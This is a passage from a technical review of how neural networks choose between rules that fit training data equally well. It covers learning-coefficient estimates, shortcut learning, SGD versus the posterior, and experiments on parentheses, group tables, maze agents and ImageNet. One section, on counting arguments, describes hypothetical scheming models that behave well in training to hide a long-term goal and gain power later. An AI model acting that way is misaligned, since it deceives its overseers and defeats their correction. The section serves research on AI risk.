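λ̂ = nβ ( E[Lₙ(w)] − Lₙ(w\*) ),

where E is an average over weight settings w drawn with probability proportional to exp(−nβ·Lₙ(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w\*‖²). The number β, the inverse temperature, controls how strongly the draws favour low loss, and γ holds them near w\*. With a loss of w² and no γ term, the average excess loss is 1/(2nβ), so the estimate is 1/2, matching the table. With w⁴ it is 1/4.

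Researchers make the draws with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which takes small steps down the gradient of the loss and adds random noise to each. Its settings are hard to choose. Some of the SGLD runs in *The Local Learning Coefficient* diverged. In the small networks of *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), some runs moved into a different region with lower loss and produced negative estimates, which are impossible for a true λ. Smaller steps help but need longer runs. A common safeguard, described in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), is to repeat the estimate over a grid of step sizes and temperatures and choose settings from a range where the estimate doesn't depend on the step size.

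Researchers can check the method on deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear step between layers and whose λ they can calculate. In the benchmark *From Global to Local* (2025), two SGLD variants with adaptive step sizes systematically overestimated λ at typical parameter settings and erred in both directions at more redundant ones. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, trained one network, changed only γ and the SGLD step size, and got estimates that varied by orders of magnitude. They conclude that estimates are comparable only when the sampler settings stay the same. An error of 1 in the gap between two λ values changes the predicted odds by a factor of n.

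Ji and colleagues tested whether λ̂ gives any information about a large model beyond ordinary curvature, which is how steeply the loss rises quadratically in each direction. Statisticians used curvature long before singular learning theory. They used Pythia-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters, on the task of predicting the right closing bracket. Ji and colleagues examined 144 components at 154 points in training, perturbing one component at a time by amounts small enough to keep the model's predictions nearly the same. Within that range the loss was almost exactly quadratic, and the fourth-order correction was typically about 0.03% of the estimate.

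Estimates from standard SGLD runs reflected something beyond curvature. But the runs moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the estimates no longer described the solution under study. When Ji and colleagues kept the runs close enough to preserve the predictions, the estimate reflected only the prior.

Near the trained weights, the estimate was a count of the directions with noticeable curvature. That count kept growing with the inverse temperature, which stands in for sample size, and at the top of the range it roughly quadrupled with each tenfold increase. If each solution had a single λ, as the odds formula assumes, the estimate would have levelled off. The study covers one model and one artificial task and does not compare two rules that fit equally well, but it suggests that in large networks, ordinary curvature may determine the preference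 between two such rules at realistic sample sizes.

### A network whose λ has a formula

For small enough networks, λ can be calculated from a formula. Cullen and colleagues studied addition modulo p, in which a network receives two numbers from 0 to p − 1 and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by p. Networks trained on this task often show grokking, which means they fit the training pairs early but fail on held-out pairs until much later, when their accuracy on those pairs rises abruptly. Cullen and colleagues explain this as a move from a memorising solution with a high λ to a generalising solution with a lower one.

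Their network has K hidden units, each squaring a weighted sum of its inputs. For the memorising solution, they hold the first layer at its random starting weights and obtain λ = ½·p·min(l, K), where l is the number of independent patterns such random units can produce on the data. For the generalising solution, they obtain λ = ½·K·(3p − 1). The 3p counts each hidden unit's 2p incoming and p outgoing weights, and the 1 is subtracted because scaling up the incoming weights and scaling down the outgoing ones to compensate leaves the output unchanged.

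In one of Cullen and colleagues' main experiments, p is 53 and K is 1,024. The formulas give a λ of 80,896 for the generalising solution and at most 27,136 for the memorising one, but their explanation needs the opposite order. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because the memorising formula leaves out the first layer's weights. The generalising formula also assumes that all K units are distinct. They note that a solution with fewer distinct units would have a proportionally lower λ. It would need 343 or fewer to get below 27,136. But when they widened the network, the estimated λ of the final solution grew in proportion, which suggests that the trained networks do not settle on a small solution of fixed size.

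The evidence for their explanation therefore comes mainly from estimates made during training. Averaged over 100 random seeds, λ̂ rose to a peak and then fell while accuracy on held-out pairs climbed. Even if the order is right, this isn't a tie like the one in the parentheses task, because an ordinary test on held-out pairs can identify the memorising network.

### When the shortest rule is the shortcut

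Description length, the number of bits needed to write a rule down in some fixed language, is another measure of simplicity. It is closely related to λ, since stating a network's weights precisely enough for n examples takes roughly λ log₂ n bits. With a million examples, that is about 199 bits for λ = 10 and 239 bits for λ = 12, so a learner that always picks the shortest description would choose the rule with λ = 10.

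Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, argue that such a learner can easily pick a shortcut. In one example, the intended rule accepts a string if it consists of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s. The training data are all strings of up to four symbols, of which the rule accepts only 01 and 0011. A rule that accepts only those two strings also fits the data perfectly and may be shorter than a procedure that compares the two halves, but it wrongly rejects 000111. In another example, the network must decide whether two marked points lie on opposite sides of a ring. In every negative training example the points lie on separate rings, so checking whether any path connects them is enough to fit the data.

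The theory that justifies preferring short rules covers only the training distribution. Yang and colleagues restate the standard result that if a learner picks the shortest rule that fits n examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error rate on new examples from the same distribution is at most (length in bits × ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n. With n = 10,000 and δ = 1%, this bound is about 0.74% for a 100-bit shortcut and about 1.43% for a 200-bit intended rule. The shortcut has the better guarantee because it is shorter, but the guarantee does not apply to the inputs on which the shortcut fails.

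They also prove a result about irrelevant context. Suppose the right answer to a subproblem depends only on the subproblem, but the model also sees the surrounding text. Suppose also that some rule that uses the surrounding text fits the data and is shorter than every fitting rule that ignores it. Then the shorter rule's answer to at least one training subproblem must change when the text around that subproblem changes.

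To test the idea, they trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions. One model read all the written working, and the other read only the current subproblem. On workings no longer than those in training, both were at least 99.6% accurate. On workings 25% to 50% longer than the training limit, accuracy fell to 24.5% for the model that read everything and was 99.3% for the other. These results fit the argument, but the experiment did not measure the lengths of the rules the models learned.

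### Does gradient training follow the posterior?

Every prediction so far concerns the Bayesian posterior, but engineers train networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. Wang and Murfet's reasoning assumes that SGD finds the solutions the posterior favours, which they call "a hypothesis rather than a theorem". *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) describes a related claim, the volume hypothesis, which says that, apart from the loss, the relative volumes of different regions are the main influence on which networks gradient descent produces.

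Mingard and colleagues made the most extensive attempt to check this directly. For each combination of network, dataset and training method, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks from fresh random weights, stopping each one as soon as it classified every training example correctly. They recorded how each network labelled a test set and counted how often each distinct labelling appeared, treating each as a separate function. They estimated the posterior probability of these functions using Gaussian processes, which match the behaviour of networks with infinitely wide layers.

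The two sets of probabilities agreed well for several types of network, on images of digits and clothing, film reviews and radar data. The posterior probabilities of functions that fit the training data varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude, and the few most probable functions also accounted for most of what SGD found. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) had reported similar agreement for a small network, with some signs that SGD can differ from random sampling.

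This is good evidence that SGD rarely finds functions with a negligible posterior probability, but weaker evidence about which of two plausible rules it favours. On a scale of hundreds of orders of magnitude, a discrepancy of a factor of 100 is barely visible, yet it would be enough to reverse a 10 to 1 preference between a shortcut and the intended rule. Mingard and colleagues also report smaller differences that depend on the optimiser and its settings.

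In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) object that the infinite-width approximations do not directly apply to practical networks. They also try to reconcile two studies of finite networks that disagree. Peleg and Hein (2024) drew weights at random until a network classified all its training examples correctly, and found that the resulting networks did worse on new data than networks trained by SGD. They could use at most 32 training examples, because random guessing becomes too slow with more. Yang and co-workers (2026), not the group that studied recursive models, used simulation methods from molecular dynamics on much larger datasets. In many of their models, most of the low-loss volume consisted of networks that did at least as well on new data as those trained by SGD.

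Pakman and colleagues suspected that the size of the dataset explained the difference. They took networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each of which could only be +1 or −1, and estimated how many weight settings gave each combination of training and test accuracy for 30, 300 and 600 training images. SGD's advantage over random sampling generally shrank as the number of images grew. This fits singular learning theory, whose formulas are approximations for large datasets, but 600 images is still a small dataset. All of these comparisons also measure accuracy on ordinary test data, where a shortcut and an intended rule that tie exactly would score the same.

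Theory links SGD to the posterior only under certain conditions. With a constant step size, the randomness of the batches keeps the weights moving around a minimum, and over time they follow a fixed probability distribution. According to *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017), this distribution can be close to the posterior or far from it, depending on the training settings. Cullen and colleagues derive a similar result in which the learning rate divided by the batch size acts as a temperature. Their result assumes that the noise is equally strong in all directions of weight space, and training must also last long enough for the weights to cross between regions. A network that settles early in the shortcut's region may never reach the intended rule's region, however probable that region is under the posterior. In linear classifiers without a penalty on large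 weights, gradient training converges to the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes, whereas the posterior spreads over every boundary that fits the data.

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, describe a case where the training method influences the choice. They use coloured images of handwritten digits, where colour is the shortcut and the digit is the intended feature. Networks learned the colour quickly, and the digit became dominant only later. In their mathematical model, gradient descent on the whole dataset favours the part of the network that uses the shortcut, while SGD with small batches favours the part that uses the intended feature. Smaller batches also reduced reliance on colour in their experiments. The model assumes that the network contains a separate part for each feature, and their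 definition of a shortcut relies on inputs where the two features conflict, so the result applies more to near-ties than to exact ties. Still, the batch size does not appear in the free energy, so a choice that changes with it cannot depend on λ alone.

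## Experiments in which two rules fit the training set perfectly

To find out which rule gradient training leads to when two rules fit the data equally well, researchers can train many networks on the same data and count how many learn each rule. The task has to be small enough to repeat hundreds of times, and the researchers have to know the candidate rules in advance so they can test the networks on examples where the rules give different answers. Three studies did this with strings of parentheses, multiplication tables and small mazes.

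### Parentheses

Li and colleagues trained 270 transformers on the parentheses data, which the nesting rule and the counting rule both fit perfectly. The networks had one, two or three layers, with 90 of each. The researchers also varied the number of attention heads in each layer and the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which they set to 0, 0.001 or 0.01. They trained every combination with five sets of random starting weights and three random orders of the examples. Each network went through 200,000 strings five times, and all 270 were at least 99% accurate on new strings from the training distribution.

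The two rules give different answers on every test string, such as `())(`, so a network that checks nesting scores 100% and a network that counts parentheses scores 0%.

| Layers | Weights | Networks | Pure counting (0%) | First symbol (about 55%) | Close to nesting (90% or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53,000 | 90 | 61 | 18 | 0 |
| 2 | 103,000 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 153,000 | 90 | 5 | 0 | 13 |

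The other 158 networks fall between these columns. Only three of the 270 labelled every test string False.

The 18 first-symbol networks labelled a test string True if it began with an opening parenthesis and False if it began with a closing one. They can't have relied on the first symbol alone for strings like those in training, because they would have got many wrong. In effect, they followed the rule "equal numbers, and the first symbol opens", which also fits all the training data. They scored about 55% because every properly nested string begins with an opening parenthesis, so removing the nested strings from the equal-number ones leaves slightly more than half beginning with a closing one.

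No one-layer network learned to check nesting. The check takes two steps, because a network must compute the running count at each position and then look for a position where it is negative. Li and colleagues found attention heads that track the running count in the second and third layers of their networks, but never in the first, and they suggest that this may be why one-layer networks don't learn the nesting rule. If they are right, a one-layer network could not learn that rule from these data and could learn only counting or the first-symbol rule.

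Weight decay pushed one-layer networks towards counting and two-layer networks towards nesting. Without it, 18 of the 30 one-layer networks relied on the first symbol, while all 60 trained with it, at either of two strengths, learned to count. Most one-layer networks seem to have passed through a first-symbol phase early in training. Weight decay apparently removed what remained of that phase, which made no difference to accuracy on ordinary strings. Li and colleagues class all 30 two-layer networks trained with weight decay of 0.01 as having learned nesting. The three-layer networks varied most, with 20 scoring below 10% and 13 scoring 90% or more.

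In Li and colleagues' experiments, the same weight decay penalty favoured different rules in networks of different depth. Engineers often describe weight decay as a preference for simple solutions. The result fits that description if a rule's simplicity depends on the network that computes it, as singular learning theory holds, but Li and colleagues did not measure λ, the theory's measure of complexity.

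The number of attention heads had no detectable effect, but the random seed had a large one. Changing only the starting weights, or only the order of the examples, often moved a network's score on the test strings by ten points or more, and in extreme cases by over 90. These two changes had effects of about the same size. Networks that converged on the nesting rule often did so long after they had learned to handle strings like those in training, whereas networks could converge on the counting rule early. Only 53% of the transformers had converged on either rule by the end of training.

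Li and colleagues also trained LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a string one symbol at a time and updates an internal memory. Every LSTM that mastered strings like those in training scored above 60% on the test strings, so none of them learned the counting rule. The LSTMs had the same training data as the transformers, but reading from left to right suits keeping a running count.

### English questions

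Li and colleagues repeated part of the study on a second task with 79 larger transformers, each with six layers and about 19 million weights. These networks learned to turn English statements into yes-or-no questions. Given "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", a network should produce "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" It could get this answer by moving the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, or by moving whichever auxiliary comes first. In every training sentence the main clause's auxiliary came first, so the two rules gave the same question.

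The two rules produce different questions from "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", and moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", which is ungrammatical. The 79 networks had the same design and training settings and differed essentially only in the random seed. All of them were perfect on held-out sentences of the training type. Li and colleagues scored each network by the average probability it gave to the main clause's auxiliary at the position where the rules disagree. Judging from the accuracy figures they report for their prediction method, that average was above one half for 53 of the 79.

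### Predicting the rule from attention

An engineer who has only data like the training set might still want to know which rule a network learned. Li and colleagues tried to infer this from the networks' attention. For each position in a string, an attention head computes weights over the positions it can see and passes on a mixture of their information in those proportions. In the parentheses networks, the label depends on what the heads collect at a special marker at the end of the string.

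Li and colleagues looked for heads whose attention at the end marker depended on the running count. A position is a violation if its running count is below zero. A violation-detecting head puts more weight on violations than on other positions. A sign-matching head does the same if the last symbol of the string is a violation, but otherwise puts more weight on the other positions. In `()))`, where the count runs 1, 0, −1, −2, both heads would put more weight on the last two symbols. In `())(((`, where it runs 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 2, the violation-detecting head would put more weight on the third symbol and the sign-matching head would put more on the rest. Both strings can occur in training because they have unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Li and colleagues classified a head as one of these types if it followed the pattern on at least 80% of the training-type strings that contained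 both violations and other positions.

Such a head predicted how a network would label strings it had never seen. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a qualifying head labelled more than half of the test strings False. About a third of the networks that labelled most test strings False had no such head, so the method missed them.

Attention helps most in identifying nesting networks when their design is new, and even then the predictions are far from certain. Li and colleagues fitted three predictors on 150 networks and tested them on the other 120. They measured the chance that each predictor would rank a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind, where guessing gives 0.5. The head rule scored 0.85, a statistical model using five summary measures of attention scored 0.88, and a model that used only depth, width and weight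 decay scored 0.95. But the last model relied on having been fitted on other networks with the same settings. When the test networks had a combination of depth and weight decay missing from the fitting set, it scored 0.54, while the head rule scored 0.73 and the attention measures 0.75.

For the English questions, Li and colleagues looked for an attention head in the first three layers that attends strongly to the main clause's auxiliary just before the network writes the question. Of the 79 networks, 59 had one. The reported figures imply that 45 of those 59 (76%) favoured the main clause's auxiliary on the ambiguous sentences, compared with 8 of the 20 without one (40%).

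Li and colleagues tested whether these heads carry out the nesting rule by ablation, which means disabling a component and observing what changes. They forced every head in a parentheses network to spread its attention evenly over all earlier symbols. Accuracy on training-type strings fell by only 0.6% on average. On the test strings, the effect depended on the kind of head, this time classified by its behaviour on those strings. Networks with violation-detecting heads got worse at nesting, as expected if those heads carry out the rule, but networks with sign-matching heads got better.

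A sign-matching head can hinder the nesting rule because every test string ends with a running count of zero, so the string's last symbol is never a violation. In `())(`, such a head attends to the first, second and fourth symbols and away from the third, which is the only evidence that the string is badly nested. The presence of such a head still predicts that a network follows the nesting rule, because networks that learn to track the running count tend to develop one, perhaps as a side effect. A quarter of the heads that matched signs on training-type strings favoured violations on the test strings instead.

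In the English networks, ablating the predictive heads changed the score on ambiguous sentences by less than one percentage point on average and left accuracy on ordinary sentences perfect. The attention pattern predicted which rule a network followed, but there was no sign that it caused the network to follow that rule. Li and colleagues argue that prediction is a worthwhile aim in itself, but it relies on patterns seen across a population of networks whose out-of-distribution behaviour the researchers already knew. For larger models, researchers have no such population and seldom have a list of the candidate rules.

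### Two multiplication tables

In the English task, only one of the two rules gives grammatical questions. Wu and Jaburi used mathematical groups to design a task in which neither rule is more clearly the intended one. A group is a set of elements with a way of combining any two of them to get an element of the set, and the results can be written out as a multiplication table. Small networks trained on about 40% of the entries in such a table can often learn the rest, usually by grokking.

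In a small example, two rules each combine a pair of elements, where an element is a number from 0 to 2 together with a switch that is on or off. Under both rules, the result's switch is on if exactly one of the two switches was on. The first rule adds the two numbers and takes the remainder after dividing by 3. The second does the same when the first element's switch is off, but when that switch is on, it subtracts the second number instead of adding it. Each rule's table has 36 entries, and the two tables agree on 24. They disagree on, for example, (1, on) combined with (1, off), where the first rule gives the number 2 and the second gives 0. A network trained only on the 24 shared entries could fill in the other 12 by either rule.

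Wu and Jaburi used larger groups built in the same way, and networks with a single hidden layer. One pair was S5, the group of all 120 rearrangements of five objects, and A5×Z2, which also has 120 elements and combines the 60 rearrangements that take an even number of swaps with an on-off switch. Their tables agree on 7,920 of 14,400 entries, or 55%. They trained 100 networks on all the shared entries, varying only the random starting weights. About four networks learned S5, about six learned A5×Z2, and the other 90 or so learned the training entries but completed neither table. Because so few succeeded, Wu and Jaburi draw no conclusion about which group the networks favoured.

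They did find a preference, for S4 over A4×Z2, in a much larger run. S4 is the group of the 24 rearrangements of four objects, and A4×Z2 is its counterpart with a switch. By the same construction, their multiplication tables should agree on 336 of 576 entries. Wu and Jaburi trained 10,000 networks on the shared entries, using a smaller network of about 4,000 weights to save computation. About 650 learned S4, about 50 learned A4×Z2 and about 9,300 learned neither.

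Despite these failures, the networks were able to generalise. For the larger pair, Wu and Jaburi also trained networks on a random 60% of the shared entries, or a third of the full table. Every network then got the remaining shared entries right, and some went on to learn one of the groups completely. All of them would therefore have scored perfectly on an ordinary held-out test.

Other pairs of groups behaved differently. In one pair with 96 elements, the tables agreed on 75% of entries, and the networks learned only the group in which the order of combination doesn't matter. Wu and Jaburi suspected that the networks favoured this group because it was simpler, but found no measure of a group's complexity that predicted the choice in general. In another pair, with 100 elements, the networks learned neither group. Wu and Jaburi think this may be because some answers appear more often than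 others in the shared entries, whereas every answer appears equally often in the full tables.

### Does the simpler solution win?

Wu and Jaburi used the 10,000 runs to test whether the rule a network learned was related to its local learning coefficient (LLC). For each finished network they recorded the estimated LLC, the training loss and the weight norm, which is the overall size of the weights. Networks that learned S4 tended to be lower on all three. Those that learned A4×Z2 tended to have a higher LLC and loss, though both were still typically lower than in networks that learned neither. We would expect this pattern if training favours solutions with a low LLC and S4 is the simpler solution for these networks.

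But the LLC and the final training loss were strongly correlated across networks, and the loss also correlated moderately with the weight norm. Training may therefore have favoured S4 because its solution reaches a low loss with small weights, and these data are not enough to separate this explanation from the one based on λ. The differences in loss also mean that the finished networks did not fit the training data equally well. In the odds formula of singular learning theory, a lower loss favours a solution whatever its λ, so the effect of λ alone remains unmeasured.

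Wu and Jaburi did not expect the correlation. Within a single training run, the LLC often rises as the loss falls, because better-fitting solutions tend to be more complex. Wu and Jaburi suspect the correlation is a quirk of one-hidden-layer networks trained on groups.

Many networks that learned neither group also had a low LLC and a low loss. They may have found simple rules that complete the table without matching any group. A low LLC therefore does not show that a network has learned one of the rules the experimenter had in mind.

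For the larger pair, Wu and Jaburi also tracked the LLC during training. When a network learned either group, its estimated LLC dropped sharply just as its accuracy on the unseen entries rose. Among networks that learned neither group, the estimate sometimes fell and sometimes stayed high.

### When a run's outcome becomes fixed

The group experiments used the whole training set at every step, so nothing was random after the starting weights were set, and those weights determined the result. Wu and Jaburi wanted to know how far into training a run had to be before small disturbances would no longer change its result.

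They saved the weights at evenly spaced points in training, made copies of each save with a little random noise added, and trained the copies further to see which rule each one learned. They considered a run committed once all the copies learned the same rule as the original. Runs became robust to the noise some time after the start, but well before the group they would learn could be predicted from their answers on the unseen entries. In one run, the network drifted briefly towards A5×Z2 around the 600th pass through the data, and its sensitivity to noise rose again before it returned to S5.

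A stress test partway through training can therefore fail to show an engineer which rule the network will learn, even when the outcome is in effect already settled. The outcome is also settled during a limited period, when an intervention might take little effort. Wu and Jaburi did not test such interventions, and a noise test needs many continued runs for every network.

Once a network had learned either group, its answers on the unseen entries usually stopped changing. Networks that learned neither group often kept changing those answers late in training, although their answers on the training entries stayed the same. Wu and Jaburi kept the learning rate constant, and they think these late changes would probably have been less apparent if the rate had shrunk over time.

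Another test showed that networks usually, but not always, keep a group they have learned. Wu and Jaburi first trained networks on random samples of the full S5 table, which identify the group, so the networks consistently learned it. They then continued training on only the entries that S5 shares with A5×Z2. About 7% of the networks partly lost S5 while keeping perfect accuracy on the shared entries, and a few of these later learned it again. When the networks learned A5×Z2 first instead, 8% lost it. Training on the shared entries doesn't penalise a network for losing its original rule as long as its answers on those entries stay correct.

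### Yellow lines and yellow gems

In the third study, on reinforcement learning, Langosco and colleagues, who also ran the coin and cheese experiments, trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem, suggesting that it had learned colour rather than shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the cause and found that the original evidence was weaker than it seemed, because the agent sees a shrunken image of the maze. In the largest mazes, the shrinking made lines invisible about half the time and gems only about 20% of the time.

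They built a simpler version with five-by-five mazes, no dead ends and objects in pure colours. A training run took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents.

An agent can fail on a new task because it has become incompetent or because it competently pursues the wrong object. Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured competence and preference separately, testing each agent in the same 1,000 unseen mazes, each with two objects. They measured competence by the average number of steps an agent took to reach either object, which was about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for one moving at random. They measured preference by the share of mazes in which the agent reached a given object first. An agent heading for one object sometimes steps on the other by accident. When the researchers paired the yellow line with an invisible object, an agent stepped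 on the invisible one first about 20% of the time, so a share of 80% counts as a full preference.

In one experiment, 100 agents were trained to reach a yellow line, with only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the training mazes, differing between them. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most agents strongly preferred the gem, apparently following colour over shape, and a few showed no preference while staying competent. When the line was green, many of the same agents went for the line and others went for the gem, again competently. When the line was blue, they went for the gem, though some became less competent.

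Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace this to the way the agents receive images, as separate red, green and blue channels. Pure yellow is full red plus full green with no blue, so an agent can find a yellow line on a black background using the red channel, the green channel or both, and get the same training reward. A green line doesn't show up in the red channel, so an agent that relies on that channel heads for the gem. In the green channel both objects are equally bright, and the line has the shape the agent was trained on. The apparent choice between colour and shape may therefore come largely from an arbitrary choice of channel.

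To test this, they trained 100 new agents against plain black backgrounds, because the original background textures were not spread evenly over the three channels. The difference between the red-line and green-line results mostly disappeared. When both lines were present, the agents split roughly evenly between red and green, and many had no strong preference. If the channel explanation is right, agents that prefer the green line to the red one should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. They tended to, and the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second.

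This does not explain all the results. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests it had learned something about shape as well. In another experiment, 100 agents learned to reach a red line on a black background, so the line appeared in only one color channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected this to leave the agents no arbitrary choice. But when offered a yellow line and a red gem, the agents again divided roughly evenly between them, and the researchers say they cannot explain why.

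Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels. Only one agent was highly competent and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A developer who trained and compared ten agents would very probably not see this preference, but could still deploy an agent that has it. They caution that mazes this simple may not require agents to learn any meaningful notion of shape, so the results do not show how agents with richer vision would behave.

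### The counting argument

Some researchers on AI risk have tried to predict which type of solution future systems will learn when several fit the training data equally well, by comparing how many solutions of each type would fit. The general form of this argument, according to *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026), is that if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect to get an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y.

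Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, considers a model that behaves well in training only because it has some other long-term goal and wants to get through training unchanged. In training, such a model is indistinguishable from one that has the intended goal, so which one training produces depends on inductive bias. Hubinger compares three kinds of model that all perform perfectly in training. There is essentially one way to have exactly the designers' goal built in, and there are somewhat more ways to have a goal that refers to what the designers want. But a model that merely plays along can have almost any long-term goal. Hubinger uses the size of each class as a first estimate of its simplicity, since a larger target takes fewer bits to specify. By this measure, a class with 1,024 times as many members is ten bits simpler. He adds that the deceptive model is slower,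 because it has to work out at each step that playing along serves its goal.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, sets out a similar argument but is more doubtful of it. He calls a model a schemer if it performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. If training rewards a model for collecting gold coins, a model that is not a schemer needs a fairly specific goal, such as gold coins, something closely correlated with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness over all of future time. The argument is that there are more possible schemers, so training should produce one, other things being equal.

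The last step assumes that training is equally likely to select any individual model that performs well, and Carlsmith doesn't see why it should be. He compares it to guessing where someone will eat. A town may have ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but a person who prefers Mexican food may still choose the Mexican one. Someone who doesn't know the diner's taste should spread the probability over cuisines more than over individual restaurants. Carlsmith still gives some weight to a vaguer version of the argument, that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, and puts the chance of scheming at about 25% for advanced, goal-directed models trained with standard methods.

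Belrose and Pope (2024) parody the counting argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Far more functions fit a training set and fail on new data than fit it and generalise, so by the same reasoning neural networks should almost always overfit. Their example is a network trained on 992 addition problems out of the 100 million possible pairs of four-digit numbers. Almost every function that gets those 992 right is wrong nearly everywhere else, yet such networks generalise. Training can also reach bad solutions. Belrose and Pope cite experiments in which researchers deliberately trained networks to do well on the training set but no better than chance on the test set, and these networks lay close to the ones that ordinary training finds.

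Belrose and Pope argue that both arguments go wrong by relying on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no known reason to favour any. The principle gives different results depending on how one divides up the outcomes. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at 0.1% or less.

Hubinger and other readers replied that a sound version of the counting argument counts weight settings rather than functions. Simple functions correspond to many more weight settings than complicated ones, so this version doesn't predict overfitting. It is essentially the volume calculation of singular learning theory. But another commenter asked what counting still contributes once some solutions are much more probable than others. If volumes determine which solution training finds, counting the possible goals isn't enough, and someone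 has to estimate the volumes.

The multiplication tables directly test the parody. After a network has learned the 336 entries that the tables of S4 and A4×Z2 share, 240 entries remain, each with 24 possible answers. About 10^331 functions therefore fit the training data, and two of them are the groups' full tables. If training drew from these functions with equal chance, an experiment would almost certainly never produce either group. But about 700 of 10,000 networks learned one of the two, and they learned S4 about 13 times as often as A4×Z2.

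But the same runs count against the reassurance that Belrose and Pope draw from generalisation. Their addition network trained on a random sample of the problems it would later face, which ruled out most of the bad functions. When two rules fit the training data equally well, the data contain no examples of the inputs on which the rules differ. Wu and Jaburi's networks generalised well within the training distribution, filling in held-out shared entries perfectly, yet most networks trained on the shared entries completed neither group's table.

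The outcome is not always this uncertain. Hubinger considers two possibilities, that training runs converge on much the same solution or that the solution depends on the particular path training takes, and leans slightly towards the first. The parentheses networks provide evidence for both. All 30 two-layer networks with the strongest weight decay learned the nesting rule, while three-layer networks ranged from pure counting to near-perfect nesting. Hubinger also illustrates inductive bias with a classifier that could sort objects by colour or by shape and always learns colour. The maze agents suggest that such a preference can depend on which colours the experimenter uses.

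None of these networks has long-term goals or could plan to deceive anyone, so how often they learned each rule doesn't estimate the chance of scheming. Hubinger says that chance depends on how strongly training favours one class of models over another. He contrasts a disadvantage of 10 bits, which modest changes to training might overcome, with one of 10,000. In the S4 experiment, the gap between the two groups was about 3.7 bits, and networks that learned neither outnumbered those that learned S4 by about 3.8 bits. Both figures come from one architecture and one pair of tables. In the parentheses experiment, adding a layer and some weight decay raised the share of networks that learned the nesting rule from none to all.

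## Image and medical models that match on the test set and differ elsewhere

Researchers had a list of candidate rules for the parentheses and the mazes, but nobody has one for a network that classifies photographs or retinal images. The retraining method that D'Amour and colleagues described in 2020 doesn't need such a list, and they tried it on image and medical models.

### The retraining protocol

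The researchers train the same pipeline several times on the same data, changing only something that should not matter, usually the random seed. They check that the resulting models score almost equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Those that pass belong to F\*, the set of near-best predictors. The researchers then run one or more stress tests on each model. Some tests use a new distribution, such as images from another camera. Others score subgroups of the ordinary test set separately, or alter individual inputs to see whether the model's answer changes when it should not.

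If the copies' stress-test scores vary, D'Amour and colleagues compare that variation with the variation on the ordinary test set, or with the gaps between different architectures. They also check whether the ordinary test score predicts the stress-test score, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two scores put the models in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. If the copy with the best test score also did best on the stress test, an engineer could have picked it from the test scores, so the copies were not really tied. Finally, they ask whether the differences are systematic, meaning that they come from the models themselves and not from chance in a limited number of test images.

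The protocol can reveal a tie but can't rule one out, because the seed is only one arbitrary choice in a pipeline. Engineers also choose an optimiser, a batch size, a learning rate and a way to draw the starting weights, and D'Amour and colleagues expect that varying these too would uncover far more near-best predictors. For example, someone who compared only the 30 two-layer transformers with the strongest weight decay, all of which learned the nesting rule, might wrongly conclude that the parentheses data alone determined which rule a model learns.

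A small set of training runs can also miss an uncommon outcome. If one run in twenty goes wrong, ten runs have a 60% chance of including no bad ones. A stress test covers only behaviour that someone thought to check, and D'Amour and colleagues found that a model's score on one stress test was usually a poor predictor of its score on another.

### Photographs

Their image experiments used ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, changing only the random seed. They also made 30 copies of a larger model, BiT, by fine-tuning one network that had already been trained on 300 million pictures. They then ran two stress tests on both sets of copies. The first, ImageNet-C, contains the ImageNet test photographs with artificial corruptions such as pixelation, and they used the versions with the highest intensity. The second,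 ObjectNet, contains crowdsourced photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions.

| Test images | ResNet-50: mean accuracy, % (standard deviation) | BiT: mean accuracy, % (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, clean | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
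| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

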